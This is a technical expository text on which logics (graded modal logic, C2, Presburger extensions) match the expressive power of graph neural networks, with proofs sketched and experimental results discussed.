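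Maarten de Rijke had proved a version of this theorem in 2000, but for all structures, including infinite ones, and he listed the finite case as an open problem. Barceló and colleagues needed the finite case because GNNs only run on finite graphs. The finite case doesn't follow from de Rijke's theorem. As Otto (2026) points out in *Invariance and Expressiveness* for modal logic without counting, an FO formula can be invariant on all finite structures but not on infinite ones. Otto's 2019 theorem is about directed edges, but Barceló and colleagues say its proof carries over to undirected graphs.

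The proof uses a game on two graphs. In each round, the first player picks a node in either graph, and the second player answers with a node in the other. The second player wins if, after q rounds, nodes picked in the same round have the same colours, and the edges and equalities among the picked nodes are the same in both graphs. If the second player can always win, then every FO formula with quantifiers nested at most q deep has the same truth value in both graphs.

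Otto first shows that if the formula's quantifiers are nested q deep, only the part of the unravelling down to depth 2^q − 1 matters. This limit grows exponentially because each quantifier can double the reach. For example, y is at most eight steps from x if some node is at most four steps from both. Placing unconnected graphs beside a node's own graph doesn't change the node's unravelling, so Otto adds q spare copies of the whole graph and q spare copies of the part near x. With these copies present in both cases, he compares x in the whole graph with x in a copy that lacks everything beyond the limit. The second player can answer picks near x with the corresponding node and picks far from x with a node in a spare copy, so the missing part makes no difference.

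For this argument, Otto first unravels the surroundings of x into a tree. He stops unravelling after 2^q steps and continues the tree with copies of the original graph. This keeps the structure finite, whereas a complete unravelling would be infinite because a walk can go back and forth along an edge forever.

The formula can also count only up to some limit. Suppose one node has q neighbours and another has q + 1, and every neighbour is blue and has no other edges. In q rounds the first player can pick at most q neighbours, and the second player can always answer with an unused one. So no formula with quantifiers nested q deep can distinguish q blue neighbours from q + 1. For deeper trees the limit is a larger number c, which depends on q, the depth of the tree and the number of colours.

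With both limits in place, only finitely many descriptions of a node are possible. At depth 0, a description gives the node's colour. At each further depth, it gives the node's colour and the number of neighbours that fit each description from the previous depth, with all numbers from c upwards treated as the same. Each description is a GML formula. With two colours and c = 2, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 descriptions at depth 1, because a node is red or blue and has zero, one or at least two neighbours of each colour. One of them is "red, with exactly one red neighbour and at least two blue ones".

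The formula has the same truth value at all nodes that fit the same description. Joining the descriptions for which it is true with "or" therefore gives an equivalent GML formula. For example, "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours" is true for three of the 18 descriptions, and these three differ only in the number of red neighbours.

The list is finite but can be far too long to write down. At depth 2, the same two colours and c allow up to 2 × 3¹⁸ descriptions, or about 775 million. The proof therefore shows that a GML formula exists but doesn't give a practical way to find a short one.

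*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2026) corrects a small error in the published proof. Otto's description of a node counted only the kinds of neighbours the node has. The depth-1 description of a red node with no neighbours was therefore just "red", which is also true of red nodes with neighbours. The correction adds a clause to each description requiring every neighbour to be of one of the listed kinds, and the theorem still holds.

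If a local network captures a formula, the network's number of layers already limits the depth. The limit on counting comes only from the assumption that the formula is in FO.

### More red neighbours than blue

The property "x has more red neighbours than blue ones" has no limit on counting. One layer of a local network computes it. Give red neighbours the weight 1 and blue neighbours the weight −1, so that the new entry is

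σ(number of red neighbours − number of blue neighbours).

The difference is a whole number, so the result is 1 if there are more red neighbours and 0 otherwise.

No FO formula, and therefore no GML formula, defines the property of having more red neighbours than blue. Suppose one node has q red and q blue neighbours, another has q + 1 red and q blue neighbours, and there are no other edges. The second player wins the game with q rounds because they can always choose an unused neighbour of the right colour. Any formula with quantifiers nested q deep therefore has the same truth value at both nodes, but only the second node has more red neighbours than blue. This works for every q, so it rules out every FO formula.

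This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers properties that FO can define. Any FO formula that a local network captures is equivalent to a GML formula, but local networks can also compute properties that FO can't define. Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore call the relationship asymmetric. Every GML formula has a local network that captures it, but the converse holds only for networks that compute something FO can define.

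Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, note that the theorem also holds if we replace FO with monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of nodes. That logic can define many properties that FO cannot, such as "a path leads from x to a red node", but no local network captures any of these additional properties. The theorem also implies that monadic second-order logic cannot define "more red neighbours than blue", since otherwise the property would be in GML.

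If we don't restrict attention to properties definable in a particular logic, what local networks can compute depends on the functions inside their layers. Soeteman and colleagues show that if the layers add up the neighbours' vectors and can then apply any function, the networks compute exactly the node classifiers that depend only on the WL colour after some fixed number of rounds. For any set S of whole numbers, this class contains the property "the number of x's neighbours is in S". There are more such sets than finite formulas, so no ordinary logic can define all of these properties.

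Soeteman and colleagues also show that continuous functions suffice to compute everything in this class. To test for an even number of neighbours, for example, a layer can count the neighbours and apply the function (1 + cos πn)/2, which is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. Networks built with ReLU cannot compute whether the number of neighbours is even, or whether it is prime. For FO properties, though, more complicated functions add nothing over ReLU, because sums and ReLU suffice for every GML formula and no other functions can capture more of FO.

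So we cannot assume that a trained network has a matching GML formula. Training can easily produce a layer with a positive weight for red neighbours and a negative weight for blue ones. Such a layer compares the weighted counts of red and blue neighbours. If the network's answer depends on this comparison for arbitrarily large numbers of neighbours, no FO formula is equivalent to the network.

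## How readout, aggregation and activation change the logic

The match with GML holds for networks that send messages only along edges and can sum them. Adding a readout, replacing the sum with a maximum or a mean, or changing the activation function can change which logic matches the network.

### Readout networks go beyond C2

Readout networks can capture all of C2 because a layer with a readout can count the non-neighbours that satisfy a condition, by subtracting the number of neighbours that satisfy it from the number of all nodes that do. In 2020 Barceló and colleagues left open the converse, whether every FO formula that a readout network captures is equivalent to a formula of C2. They called this "a challenging open problem", and it stayed open for five years despite attempts by several research groups.

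Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C²*, proved that the converse is false. Their counterexample is easiest to state for directed graphs, where every edge points from one node to another. The edges form a *strict linear order* if we can place the nodes in a row so that there is an edge from every node to every later node, and no other edges. FO can define this property with three conditions:

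- No node has an edge to itself.
- Between any two different nodes there is an edge in at least one direction.
- If there are edges from x to y and from y to z, then there is an edge from x to z.

The property concerns the whole graph, so as a node classifier it is true at every node or at none.

Their readout network recognises such an order by the number of incoming edges at each node, which in an order of four nodes is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The first layer turns these numbers into the powers of ten 1, 10, 100 and 1000. At each node, the second layer adds the powers of ten of all nodes with an edge to it, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111. The readout in the third layer checks that no two nodes have the same power of ten, and that a node with k incoming edges has a sum consisting of k ones. Such a sum means the k edges come from the nodes with 0, 1, ..., k − 1 incoming edges, and this holds at every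 node only if the graph is a strict linear order.

This network needs a layer that computes powers of ten and a readout function designed for this one test. Ordinary networks have neither, so the result might not have applied to them. In April 2026 Funk and Kojelis showed that plain sums and ReLU are enough. They count edges and two-step walks, which follow one edge and then another in the direction of the arrows. They proved that a graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step walks.

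With four nodes, the required numbers are 6 edges and 4 two-step walks. This table compares the order 1, 2, 3, 4 with the graph we get by reversing the edge from 1 to 3:

| Node | Outgoing edges in the order | Two-step walks from the node | Outgoing edges after the reversal | Two-step walks from the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
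| Total | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The reversal leaves the number of edges at 6 but raises the number of two-step walks to 6, so the second graph fails the test. The test needs both numbers. With three nodes, the linear order has 3 edges and 1 two-step walk. A directed cycle also has 3 edges, but it has 3 two-step walks. The graph a → b → c also has 1 two-step walk, but it has only 2 edges.

A network can compute all of these numbers with sums. It puts a 1 at every node, then adds up the 1s at the nodes each node points to, which gives that node's number of outgoing edges. Repeating the step gives the number of two-step walks that start there. The readout adds these numbers over the whole graph. It also adds up the 1s to get n, adds up n over all nodes to get n², and does the same with n² to get n³. To check that two numbers p and q are equal, the network computes ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p), which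 is 0 only if p = q. The test takes six layers.

The construction depends on the ordinary ReLU, since truncated ReLU would cap every count at 1. It also needs exact numbers on the order of n³, which floating-point arithmetic cannot represent for every n.

The original question was about undirected graphs, so both teams also encode the order with undirected edges. Hauke and Wałęga replace each directed edge with a path of three undirected edges and mark the direction by giving the two middle nodes different colours. That encoding allows several paths between the same two nodes, which would distort a count of walks. Funk and Kojelis therefore split each node into a "source" and a "sink", linked by a third node, and turn an edge from x to y into an undirected edge between the source of x and the sink of y.

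### Why C2 cannot define an order

The third condition for an order mentions three nodes, which suggests that two variables are not enough. To prove this, we need to rule out every other definition of the same property that uses only two. For this, Hauke and Wałęga use a version of the WL test that counts only up to a limit c. With c = 2, for example, the test treats {{A, A, A, B}} as {{A, A, B}}. It also uses the colours of non-neighbours, and in directed graphs it distinguishes incoming from outgoing edges.

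They prove that this test gives two nodes the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when the nodes satisfy the same C2 formulas that nest quantifiers at most ℓ deep and use "at least k" only for k up to c. Every C2 formula meets these limits for some ℓ and c. So to show that C2 cannot define an order, it is enough to find, for every ℓ and c, an order and a graph that is not an order whose nodes get the same colours.

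For ℓ = 2 and c = 2, an order of eleven nodes is enough. The first round separates node 1, which has no nodes before it, and node 2, which has only one. It separates nodes 11 and 10 in the same way, by the number of nodes after them. Nodes 3 to 9 get the same colour because each has at least two nodes before it and at least two after it. The second round also separates nodes 3, 4, 8 and 9, but nodes 5, 6 and 7 still share a colour.

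Reversing the edge from 5 to 7 means the graph is no longer an order, because the edges from 5 to 6, from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 5 form a cycle. But the reversal only changes counts that are at least 2 both before and after, so every node keeps its colour through both rounds. No C2 formula within these limits can therefore tell the two graphs apart. For larger limits, the same argument works with a longer order.

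Without the limit on counting, one round would be enough. In the order, the eleven nodes have 0, 1, ..., 10 incoming edges, but after the reversal nodes 5, 6 and 7 all have five. A network that adds up messages can use this difference on graphs of every size, whereas any single C2 formula can count only up to some fixed number. Hauke and Wałęga also show that C2 could define an order if its formulas could be infinitely long, because a formula could then require, for each number i, that no two nodes have exactly i outgoing edges.

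### Limiting what the network can count

If unlimited counting takes readout networks beyond C2, then limiting it should bring them back to a logic of this kind. An aggregation function is *bounded* if there is some number k such that it ignores repetitions of a value beyond the first k. The maximum is bounded with k = 1, because repeating a value does not change it. The sum of the k largest values is also bounded. With k = 2, a node with three blue neighbours, each contributing 1, gets 2 instead of 3. Researchers have used this sum in monotonic networks, from which they can extract logical rules.

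Cuenca Grau and colleagues found an exact match for several kinds of network with bounded aggregation:

- Local networks match GML. If k = 1, they match modal logic, which can say "some neighbour" and "all neighbours" but cannot count.
- Readout networks whose readout is also bounded match GML with global counting, which adds the quantifier "at least k nodes of the graph satisfy φ".
- Networks that aggregate over neighbours and, separately, over non-neighbours match C2. If k = 1, they match FO with two variables and no counting.

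These matches are not restricted to properties that FO can define. A network with bounded aggregation can produce only finitely many vectors, however large the graph, and each vector has a formula that describes the nodes that get it. If s vectors are possible before a layer, at most s × (k + 1)^s are possible after it in a local network. With two colours and k = 2, the limit after the first layer is 18, which is also the number of descriptions in Otto's proof. A readout raises the limit to 162.

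GML with global counting is weaker than C2. It can express "there is a green node somewhere", but not "x has exactly k non-neighbours". A bounded network can't find the number of non-neighbours by subtracting the neighbour count from the total node count, because once both counts have reached the limit, their difference no longer gives that number. The networks that match C2 therefore need a separate aggregation over non-neighbours.

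Funk and Kojelis showed that when the aggregation over neighbours is bounded, the networks capture exactly the FO formulas that have an equivalent in GML with global counting, even if the readout can be any function. Readout networks with bounded aggregation therefore cannot recognise an order.

They proved the same for all readout networks when no node has more than D neighbours, for some fixed D. On such graphs, C2 can express no more than GML with global counting. For example, if no node has more than three neighbours, "x has a blue non-neighbour" means that, for some j from 0 to 3, x has exactly j blue neighbours and the whole graph has at least j + 1 blue nodes. So we know exactly which FO formulas readout networks can capture on molecules, but not on social networks, where one person can have any number of followers.

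Funk and Kojelis keep the nodes of the graph and change only its edges. They cannot use Otto's method for local networks, which places spare copies of the graph beside the original, because a readout would count the additional nodes. Suppose a network has L layers and ignores repetitions beyond c, and call two nodes alike if the counts up to c within L − 1 steps of them are the same. If a node v has an edge to w but not to a node w′ that is like w, then replacing that edge with one to w′ changes no output of the network. If v already has edges to c nodes that are like w′, then adding an edge from v to w′ also changes no output. With enough of these changes, Funk and Kojelis make two graphs so similar that the given FO formula cannot distinguish them.

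They left open which FO properties readout networks with unlimited sums can compute, as well as the case where the sum over neighbours is unlimited and only the readout is bounded.

### The maximum and the mean

Local networks that aggregate with the maximum have exactly the expressive power of modal logic, whether or not we consider only FO properties. The mean is more complicated, and it is common in practice. The graph-learning method GraphSAGE and Pinterest's recommender system PinSAGE both use it. In *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, Moritz Schönherr and Carsten Lutz worked out what networks that use the mean can express on directed graphs, where a node's neighbours are the nodes its edges point to.

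If we can use a different network for each graph size, mean networks have the same expressive power as *ratio modal logic*. Its quantifiers refer to proportions, as in "more than half of x's neighbours are blue" or "at least a third of them are". To express "more than half" on graphs with up to ten nodes, let m be the proportion of blue neighbours. The smallest possible value of m above ½ is 5/9, which is 1/18 more than ½. If σ is the truncated ReLU, a layer can therefore compute σ(18(m − ½)), which is 1 if m is more than ½ and 0 otherwise. On larger graphs m can be closer to ½, so the weight has to be larger, and no single weight is enough for all graphs.

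A single mean network for graphs of every size can compute much less. Schönherr and Lutz assume that the functions inside the layers are continuous and that the network outputs "true" when one of its final numbers passes a threshold, both of which usually hold in practice. Under these assumptions, mean networks compute exactly the properties in *alternation-free modal logic*, among those that monadic second-order logic can define. A formula of alternation-free modal logic can apply "not" only to colours. It can use "some neighbour" or "all neighbours" but not both, except that it can always test whether a node has any neighbours.

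For a node with neighbours, "some neighbour is blue" holds if the proportion of blue neighbours is above 0, and "all neighbours are blue" holds if it is at least 1. The formula "every neighbour of x has a blue neighbour" uses both kinds of quantifier, and no continuous mean network with a threshold captures it.

To see why, suppose a network accepts a node if its final number is above t, and the formula is true at some node x that has neighbours. Replacing every node with 1,000 copies, and every edge with edges between all the copies of its two ends, changes no mean, so the final number at each copy of x is still above t. If one copy of x then gains an extra neighbour that has no blue neighbour, the formula becomes false at that copy. But the extra neighbour is one of at least 1,001, so the mean hardly changes, and since the layers are continuous, the final number hardly changes either. With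 enough copies, it stays above t, and the network wrongly accepts that copy of x.

If the network also accepts when the number is exactly t, we can argue in the other direction. Take a node x where the formula is false because some of its neighbours have neighbours but no blue ones. After copying, give each copy of those neighbours one blue neighbour. The formula becomes true, but the final number stays below t.

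The ranking of sum, maximum and mean aggregation therefore depends on whether a single network must work for graphs of every size. If each graph size can have its own network, mean can express more than maximum but less than sum. If one network must handle all sizes, mean can express less than either, at least among properties definable in monadic second-order logic. The difference between these two settings disappears for mean when the number of neighbours per node is bounded, because a single mean network can then express all of ratio modal logic.

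The result also depends on both assumptions. If the layers can contain a step function, they can turn any positive proportion into a 1, and mean networks can express all of ratio modal logic on graphs of every size. If the layers are continuous but the classification function can be anything, mean networks match full modal logic. The proof of this is valid, but no real network could use its construction, which represents "true" by irrational numbers and "false" by rational ones and has the classification function check whether a number is irrational.

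Mean networks can also compute some properties that monadic second-order logic cannot define, such as "x has more red neighbours than blue ones". The proportions of red and blue neighbours have the same denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the counts. But no single continuous mean network with a threshold can compute "more than half of x's neighbours have more than half of their own neighbours blue".

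### Comparing counts

Sum aggregation can also take networks beyond FO, and how far depends on the activation function. *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) starts with local networks that have no activation function, only a threshold at the end. Before the threshold, such a network computes a weighted sum of the number of walks of each length that start at x and the number of those walks that end at a node of each colour.

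This is enough for "more red neighbours than blue", which no FO formula defines, but not for "x has a red neighbour and a blue neighbour", which is a simple formula of modal logic. Suppose x has two neighbours, which have no other edges. They can both be red, both be blue, or be one of each. The formula is true only for the mixed pair, but the final number for that pair is exactly halfway between the other two, so it cannot be above the threshold while both of the others are below it.

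Activation functions such as the truncated ReLU remove this weakness. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, study activation functions that are *eventually constant*, which means that they stop changing below some number and above some other number. They found a logic that matches these networks exactly, including everything the networks compute beyond FO. It extends modal logic with *Presburger quantifiers*, which compare weighted counts with a whole number. For example:

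2 × (number of red neighbours) − 3 × (number of blue neighbours) ≥ 4

The name comes from Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Any other formulas of the logic can replace "red" and "blue", including ones with their own Presburger quantifiers. For networks with a readout, the counts can also range over all nodes of the graph. Without a readout, the logic is decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether some graph satisfies a given formula.

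Turning a formula into a network works as it does for GML. With r red and b blue neighbours, the example formula's entry is σ(2r − 3b − 3), where σ is the truncated ReLU. If r = 5 and b = 2, the weighted count 2r − 3b is 4 and the entry is σ(1) = 1. If b is 3 instead, the weighted count is 1 and the entry is σ(−2) = 0.

The proof in the other direction again relies on the set of possible vectors being finite. Suppose a layer multiplies the number of red neighbours by ⅓ and applies the truncated ReLU. The result is always 0, ⅔, ⅓ or 1, and a formula can describe each case. The proof needs rational weights, because a layer that computes σ(√2 r − b) can produce infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

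The table lists the matches described so far. "FO only" means that the match covers only properties that FO can define.

| Network | Logic | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Local, sum | GML | FO only |
| Local, bounded aggregation | GML | none |
| Local, maximum | modal logic | none |
| Local, mean, one network per graph size | ratio modal logic | none |
| Local, mean, one network for all graphs | alternation-free modal logic | properties definable in monadic second-order logic; continuous layers; threshold |
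| Local, sum, eventually constant activation | modal logic with Presburger quantifiers over neighbours | rational weights |
| Readout, sum, eventually constant activation | the same, also with counts over all nodes | rational weights |
| Readout, both aggregation and readout bounded | GML with global counting | none |
| Readout, only the aggregation bounded | GML with global counting | FO only |
| Readout, limited number of neighbours per node | GML with global counting | FO only |
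| Bounded aggregation over neighbours and over non-neighbours | C2 | none |
| Readout, sum, ReLU | unknown, but more than C2 | FO only |

### ReLU and truncated ReLU

Local networks can compute the same FO properties with ReLU as with truncated ReLU, but the choice of activation matters for properties outside FO. Benedikt and colleagues found such a property that local networks can compute with ReLU but not with rational weights and an eventually constant activation, such as truncated ReLU. A node x has this property if as many two-step walks from x end at green nodes as at blue ones. Computing it requires each neighbour of x to pass on its number of green neighbours minus its number of blue ones. This difference can be any integer, but truncated ReLU reduces it to 0 or 1.

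The obvious remedy is to add linear layers, which have no activation function and so can pass numbers on unchanged. ReLU networks can already do this, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Barceló, Geerts and colleagues show that with linear layers, truncated ReLU networks can compute the green-and-blue property too. They also show that, with linear layers and rational weights, all eventually constant activation functions whose two constant values differ give the same expressive power, and that combining several of them in one network adds none.

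Even with linear layers, truncated ReLU networks can't compute every number that ReLU networks can. For example, if x has r red neighbours and b blue ones, a ReLU network needs only one layer to compute ReLU(r − b), which is r − b if r is larger than b and 0 otherwise. A truncated ReLU network can compute whether r is larger than b, and a linear layer can compute r − b, but the network then has to multiply the two results, and it has no general way to do that.

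On some graphs, there is a way around this. Suppose x is white and its r red and b blue neighbours have no other edges. x computes a bit that is 1 if r is larger than b and 0 otherwise. Each red neighbour then sends the bit back to x, and each blue neighbour sends back minus the bit. The sum at x is r − b if r is larger than b and 0 otherwise, as required.

The proof uses trees in which this trick fails. Every red or blue node, except at the boundary of the tree, has two white neighbours, one with r red and b blue neighbours and the other with b red and r blue. If r and b differ, one white neighbour sends a 1 and the other sends a 0. The coloured nodes therefore receive the same total whichever of r and b is larger, and have nothing useful to send back. The trees must also be deep enough that the network cannot use their boundaries, because a truncated ReLU network can compute the excess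 on trees of limited depth.

To rule out all other tricks, Barceló, Geerts and colleagues describe every number that such a network can compute at the root of one of these trees. It is a sum of three parts:

- polynomials in r and b, with coefficients that can switch between finitely many values but stay the same when r and b trade places
- a fixed linear expression in r and b
- a part that takes only finitely many values.

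If a network could compute the excess of red over blue, max(r − b, 0), then swapping the colours would give a network for max(b − r, 0). Adding their outputs would give |r − b|, which is r − b when r is larger and b − r when b is larger, so the coefficients of r and b change sign depending on which is larger. They prove that no sum of the three parts equals |r − b| for all r and b.

This result is about networks that output numbers. It is an open question whether ReLU networks can also compute more true-or-false properties than truncated ReLU networks with linear layers. The excess does not give such a property, because deciding whether a node has more red neighbours than blue requires only the sign of r − b, which a truncated ReLU network can compute in one layer.

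## When an inexpressibility theorem predicts failure

Inexpressibility theorems cover every choice of weights and every graph, while someone who uses a GNN has one trained network and a limited range of graphs. A theorem predicts mistakes by that network only if three premises hold:

1. The model in use belongs to the class of networks that the theorem covers.
2. The task requires a property that no network in the class captures.
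3. Inputs that expose the difference occur in use.

If all three are true, the model gives wrong answers on some of those inputs, whatever its training.

An inexpressibility theorem guarantees that every network in a class makes an error on some graph, but that graph can differ from network to network and may never occur in use. We can predict failure more confidently when we can name two nodes for which every network in the class must give the same output, although the property is true at only one of them. For "x lies on a triangle", a node on a ring of three and a node on a ring of six are such a pair. If both occur in use, every local network gets at least one of them wrong, but if only the ring of three occurs, a network can be right every time.

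We can also work out how many mistakes to expect. Suppose no network in the class can distinguish 100 nodes from one another, and the property is true at 90 of them. The best possible network outputs "true" at all 100 and makes ten mistakes. The best achievable accuracy on an inexpressible property can therefore be far below 100% or close to it, depending on the data.

### Red nodes in graphs with a blue node

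Barceló and colleagues tested their theorems by training networks on the property "x is red and some node is blue". No local network captures this property, for the same reason that none captures the version with a green node, but a readout network does. They generated 5,000 training graphs with 50 to 100 nodes in five colours, 500 test graphs in the same size range, and 500 larger test graphs with 100 to 200 nodes. Half the graphs in each set had no blue nodes, and the rest typically had fewer than five blue nodes.

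The experiment used two kinds of graph. In the line graphs, all red nodes were in one half of the line and all blue nodes in the other, much as in the impossibility proof. The random graphs had fixed numbers of nodes and edges, with the edges placed at random. The table gives the proportion of nodes that each network classified correctly. GIN, the graph isomorphism network, is a local network that Xu and colleagues designed to match the WL test.

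| Network | Line: training | Line: same size | Line: larger | Random: training | Random: same size | Random: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 5 layers | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.929 |
| Local, 7 layers | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| GIN, 5 layers | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| GIN, 7 layers | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
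| Readout, 1 layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

As a baseline for these numbers, a program that always answers "false" would score between 0.76 and 0.8. Barceló and colleagues say the property is true at around 20% of nodes, and their averages of 18 nodes out of 75 give 24%.

On line graphs, the local networks could not fit even the graphs they trained on, whereas a single layer with a readout made no mistakes. But a score of 0.892 is higher than a range of seven edges can explain. Since half the graphs have no positive nodes, the others have 36 on average, all in one half of the line. At most seven of these can be within seven edges of a blue node. Getting those seven right and answering "false" everywhere else would raise the score from 0.76 to only about 0.81. The rest probably comes from other differences between the graphs with and without blue nodes. For example,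 if 36 nodes in one half of a 75-node line are positive, nearly every node in that half is red. If the graphs without blue nodes have fewer red ones, a long run of red nodes suggests that there is a blue node out of range.

On random graphs, the local network with seven layers scored 0.965 on test graphs of the training size. The property is still inexpressible on these graphs, but distances are short, so if a graph has a blue node, a red node is usually within seven edges of one. GML can express "x is red and has a blue node within seven edges", which agrees with the target at almost every node of these graphs. When Barceló and colleagues used twice as many edges as nodes, which shortens the distances further, the score with seven layers rose to 0.995, even on the larger graphs. With two layers, it was 0.864 on graphs of the training size.

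The remaining errors are about as frequent as we would expect from the theorem. With twice as many edges as nodes, a node has four neighbours on average, and about 2% of nodes (e⁻⁴) have none. A local network can only guess the label of an isolated red node. If half of the isolated nodes are red and half of the guesses are wrong, the network misclassifies about 0.5% of all nodes, which matches a score of 0.995.

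GIN scored only about 0.82 on the random graphs in the table, although the same theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't explain the difference of almost 15 percentage points between two local networks with seven layers.

### Nested formulas and a real benchmark

Barceló and colleagues also trained networks on three C2 formulas, each of which contains the one before:

- α₁: x has between 8 and 10 blue non-neighbours.
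- α₂: x has between 10 and 20 non-neighbours that satisfy α₁.
- α₃: x has between 10 and 30 non-neighbours that satisfy α₂.

The graphs were random and dense, with 40 to 50 nodes and 280 to 350 edges. A second test set had graphs with 51 to 60 nodes. Each cell gives the score on test graphs of the training size, then on the larger ones. The first row gives the score for always choosing the more common answer, calculated from the published percentages of positive nodes.

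| Network | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| Local, best of up to 10 layers | 0.826 / 0.671 | 0.695 / 0.667 | 0.636 / 0.632 |
| One readout at the end, 2 layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.860 / 0.694 | 0.775 / 0.770 |
| One readout at the end, 3 layers | 1.000 / 0.825 | 0.823 / 0.604 | 0.767 / 0.771 |
| Readout in every layer, 2 layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.897 / 0.770 | 0.799 / 0.771 |
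| Readout in every layer, 3 layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.902 / 0.836 | 0.802 / 0.748 |

For α₁ the results are as the theory predicts. The local network scores 0.826 on graphs of the training size, well above the baseline, but only 0.671 on slightly larger graphs, so whatever it learned in place of the formula depended on graph size.

The results for α₃ are much weaker evidence. Barceló and colleagues compare the local networks' scores on larger graphs with a trivial baseline of 50%. But α₃ is true at only 23% of the nodes in those graphs, so always answering "false" scores 77%, and no network does noticeably better. Training didn't find a readout network that captures α₃, although one exists.

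Networks with one readout at the end can also, in theory, capture every C2 formula. In the proof, the local layers encode each node's unravelling, to a fixed depth, as a whole number built from products of primes. The readout collects these numbers, and a final function decodes them and evaluates the formula. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that anyone could build this in practice. On α₂, three layers with one readout at the end scored 0.823 and 0.604, compared with 0.902 and 0.836 with a readout in every layer. The expressiveness theorem for C2 does not favour either design, and the difference comes from what the networks learn in training.

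They also tried a real benchmark, in which a network predicts properties of proteins from a graph of their interactions. Averaged over ten runs, the best local networks had an F1 score of 97.5 and the best readout network 95.4. The F1 score combines the proportion of positive answers that are correct with the proportion of positive cases found. Expressiveness can't explain the readout network's lower score, since setting its readout weights to zero turns it into a local network. Barceló and colleagues suggest that common benchmarks may be inadequate for testing advanced GNNs. Another possible explanation is that the task doesn't need information about the whole graph, in which case the second premise is false here and the theorem doesn't predict that local networks will fail.

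### Node identifiers and other extra features

The theorems about GML and WL assume that each node starts with one of a few colours, which means many nodes look the same. In real data, each node often has a unique vector. For example, each atom in a three-dimensional model of a molecule has different coordinates. If every node has a unique identifier, WL gives every node its own colour from the start. The first premise then fails, because the theorem doesn't cover a network that uses these identifiers.

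The gain can be smaller than it seems, because identifiers are usually arbitrary and the answer should not depend on which node has which one. Soeteman and colleagues therefore study which properties a network can compute when each node receives a different real number, called a key, and the network must give the same answers for every assignment of keys.

If the layers add up the neighbours' vectors and can then apply any function, the networks can compute every property that depends only on the part of the graph within some fixed distance of x. To compute "x lies on a triangle", for example, each neighbour of x passes on the keys of its own neighbours, and x is on a triangle if one of these keys belongs to another neighbour of x. Information still travels no further than it would without keys, though, so the networks still cannot compute "x is red and some node is blue".

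If the functions in the layers are continuous, what the network can compute depends on how its final number is converted into an answer. A local network that aggregates with the maximum normally cannot tell one neighbour from two. With keys, it can subtract the smallest key among the neighbours from the largest. It finds the smallest by negating the keys, taking the maximum and negating the result. The difference is 0 if x has one neighbour and positive if it has more. If every positive number counts as "true", the network computes "x has at least two neighbours".

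But two keys can be arbitrarily close together, so the positive output can be arbitrarily small. Keys no longer help if we require a clear margin, with an output of at least 1 for "true" and at most 0 for "false". Suppose we move all the keys towards 0. The output changes continuously, so if it was at least 1 for all assignments of different keys, it is still at least 1 when every key is 0. The same holds for outputs of at most 0. The network therefore gives the same answers when the keys contain no information. Soeteman and colleagues prove that continuous networks gain nothing from keys even if the output only has to be positive for "true" and negative for "false", never 0. Without that requirement, keys can help continuous networks, but it is still unknown whether they help those that use the common combination of sums and ReLU.

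This argument works only if the keys can be any real number. If they are whole numbers, such as row numbers in a database, two different keys differ by at least 1. The network that subtracts the smallest key from the largest then meets the stricter requirement too. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network's answers are independent of the keys, so a network that uses row numbers may give different answers when someone re-sorts the database.

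Instead of arbitrary identifiers, many designs add positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the graph. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests them on BREC, a collection of pairs of graphs that are hard to tell apart, and finds that with these encodings a single message-passing layer separates most of the pairs that WL cannot. A network's layers can also take it outside the class a theorem covers. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) gives the example of layers that weight each edge by the number of triangles it belongs to. To decide whether a theorem applies to a deployed model, we therefore need to know its input features as well as its architecture.

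### What benchmark graphs require

Even a plain local network may never be given two graphs that it needs to distinguish but can't. If the graphs are large and random, it almost certainly won't be. According to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), two rounds of WL give all n nodes of a random graph different colours with probability greater than 1 − n^(−1/7).

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, checked eleven standard datasets for classifying whole graphs. He first calculated how many of the structurally different graphs in each dataset WL can tell apart from all the others. He then grouped the graphs that WL cannot separate and gave each group its most common label, which yields the highest accuracy any network limited by WL could reach. Some of his results are below, in per cent. A graph is "unique" if the dataset contains no other graph with the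 same structure.

| Dataset | Unique graphs | Identified after 1 round | Identified after 3 rounds | Highest accuracy after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 87 | 32.32 | 96.34 | 100.00 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 97 | 94.18 | 100.00 | 99.83 |
| PROTEINS | 94 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.73 |
| REDDIT-B (discussions) | 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 42 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 88.60 |
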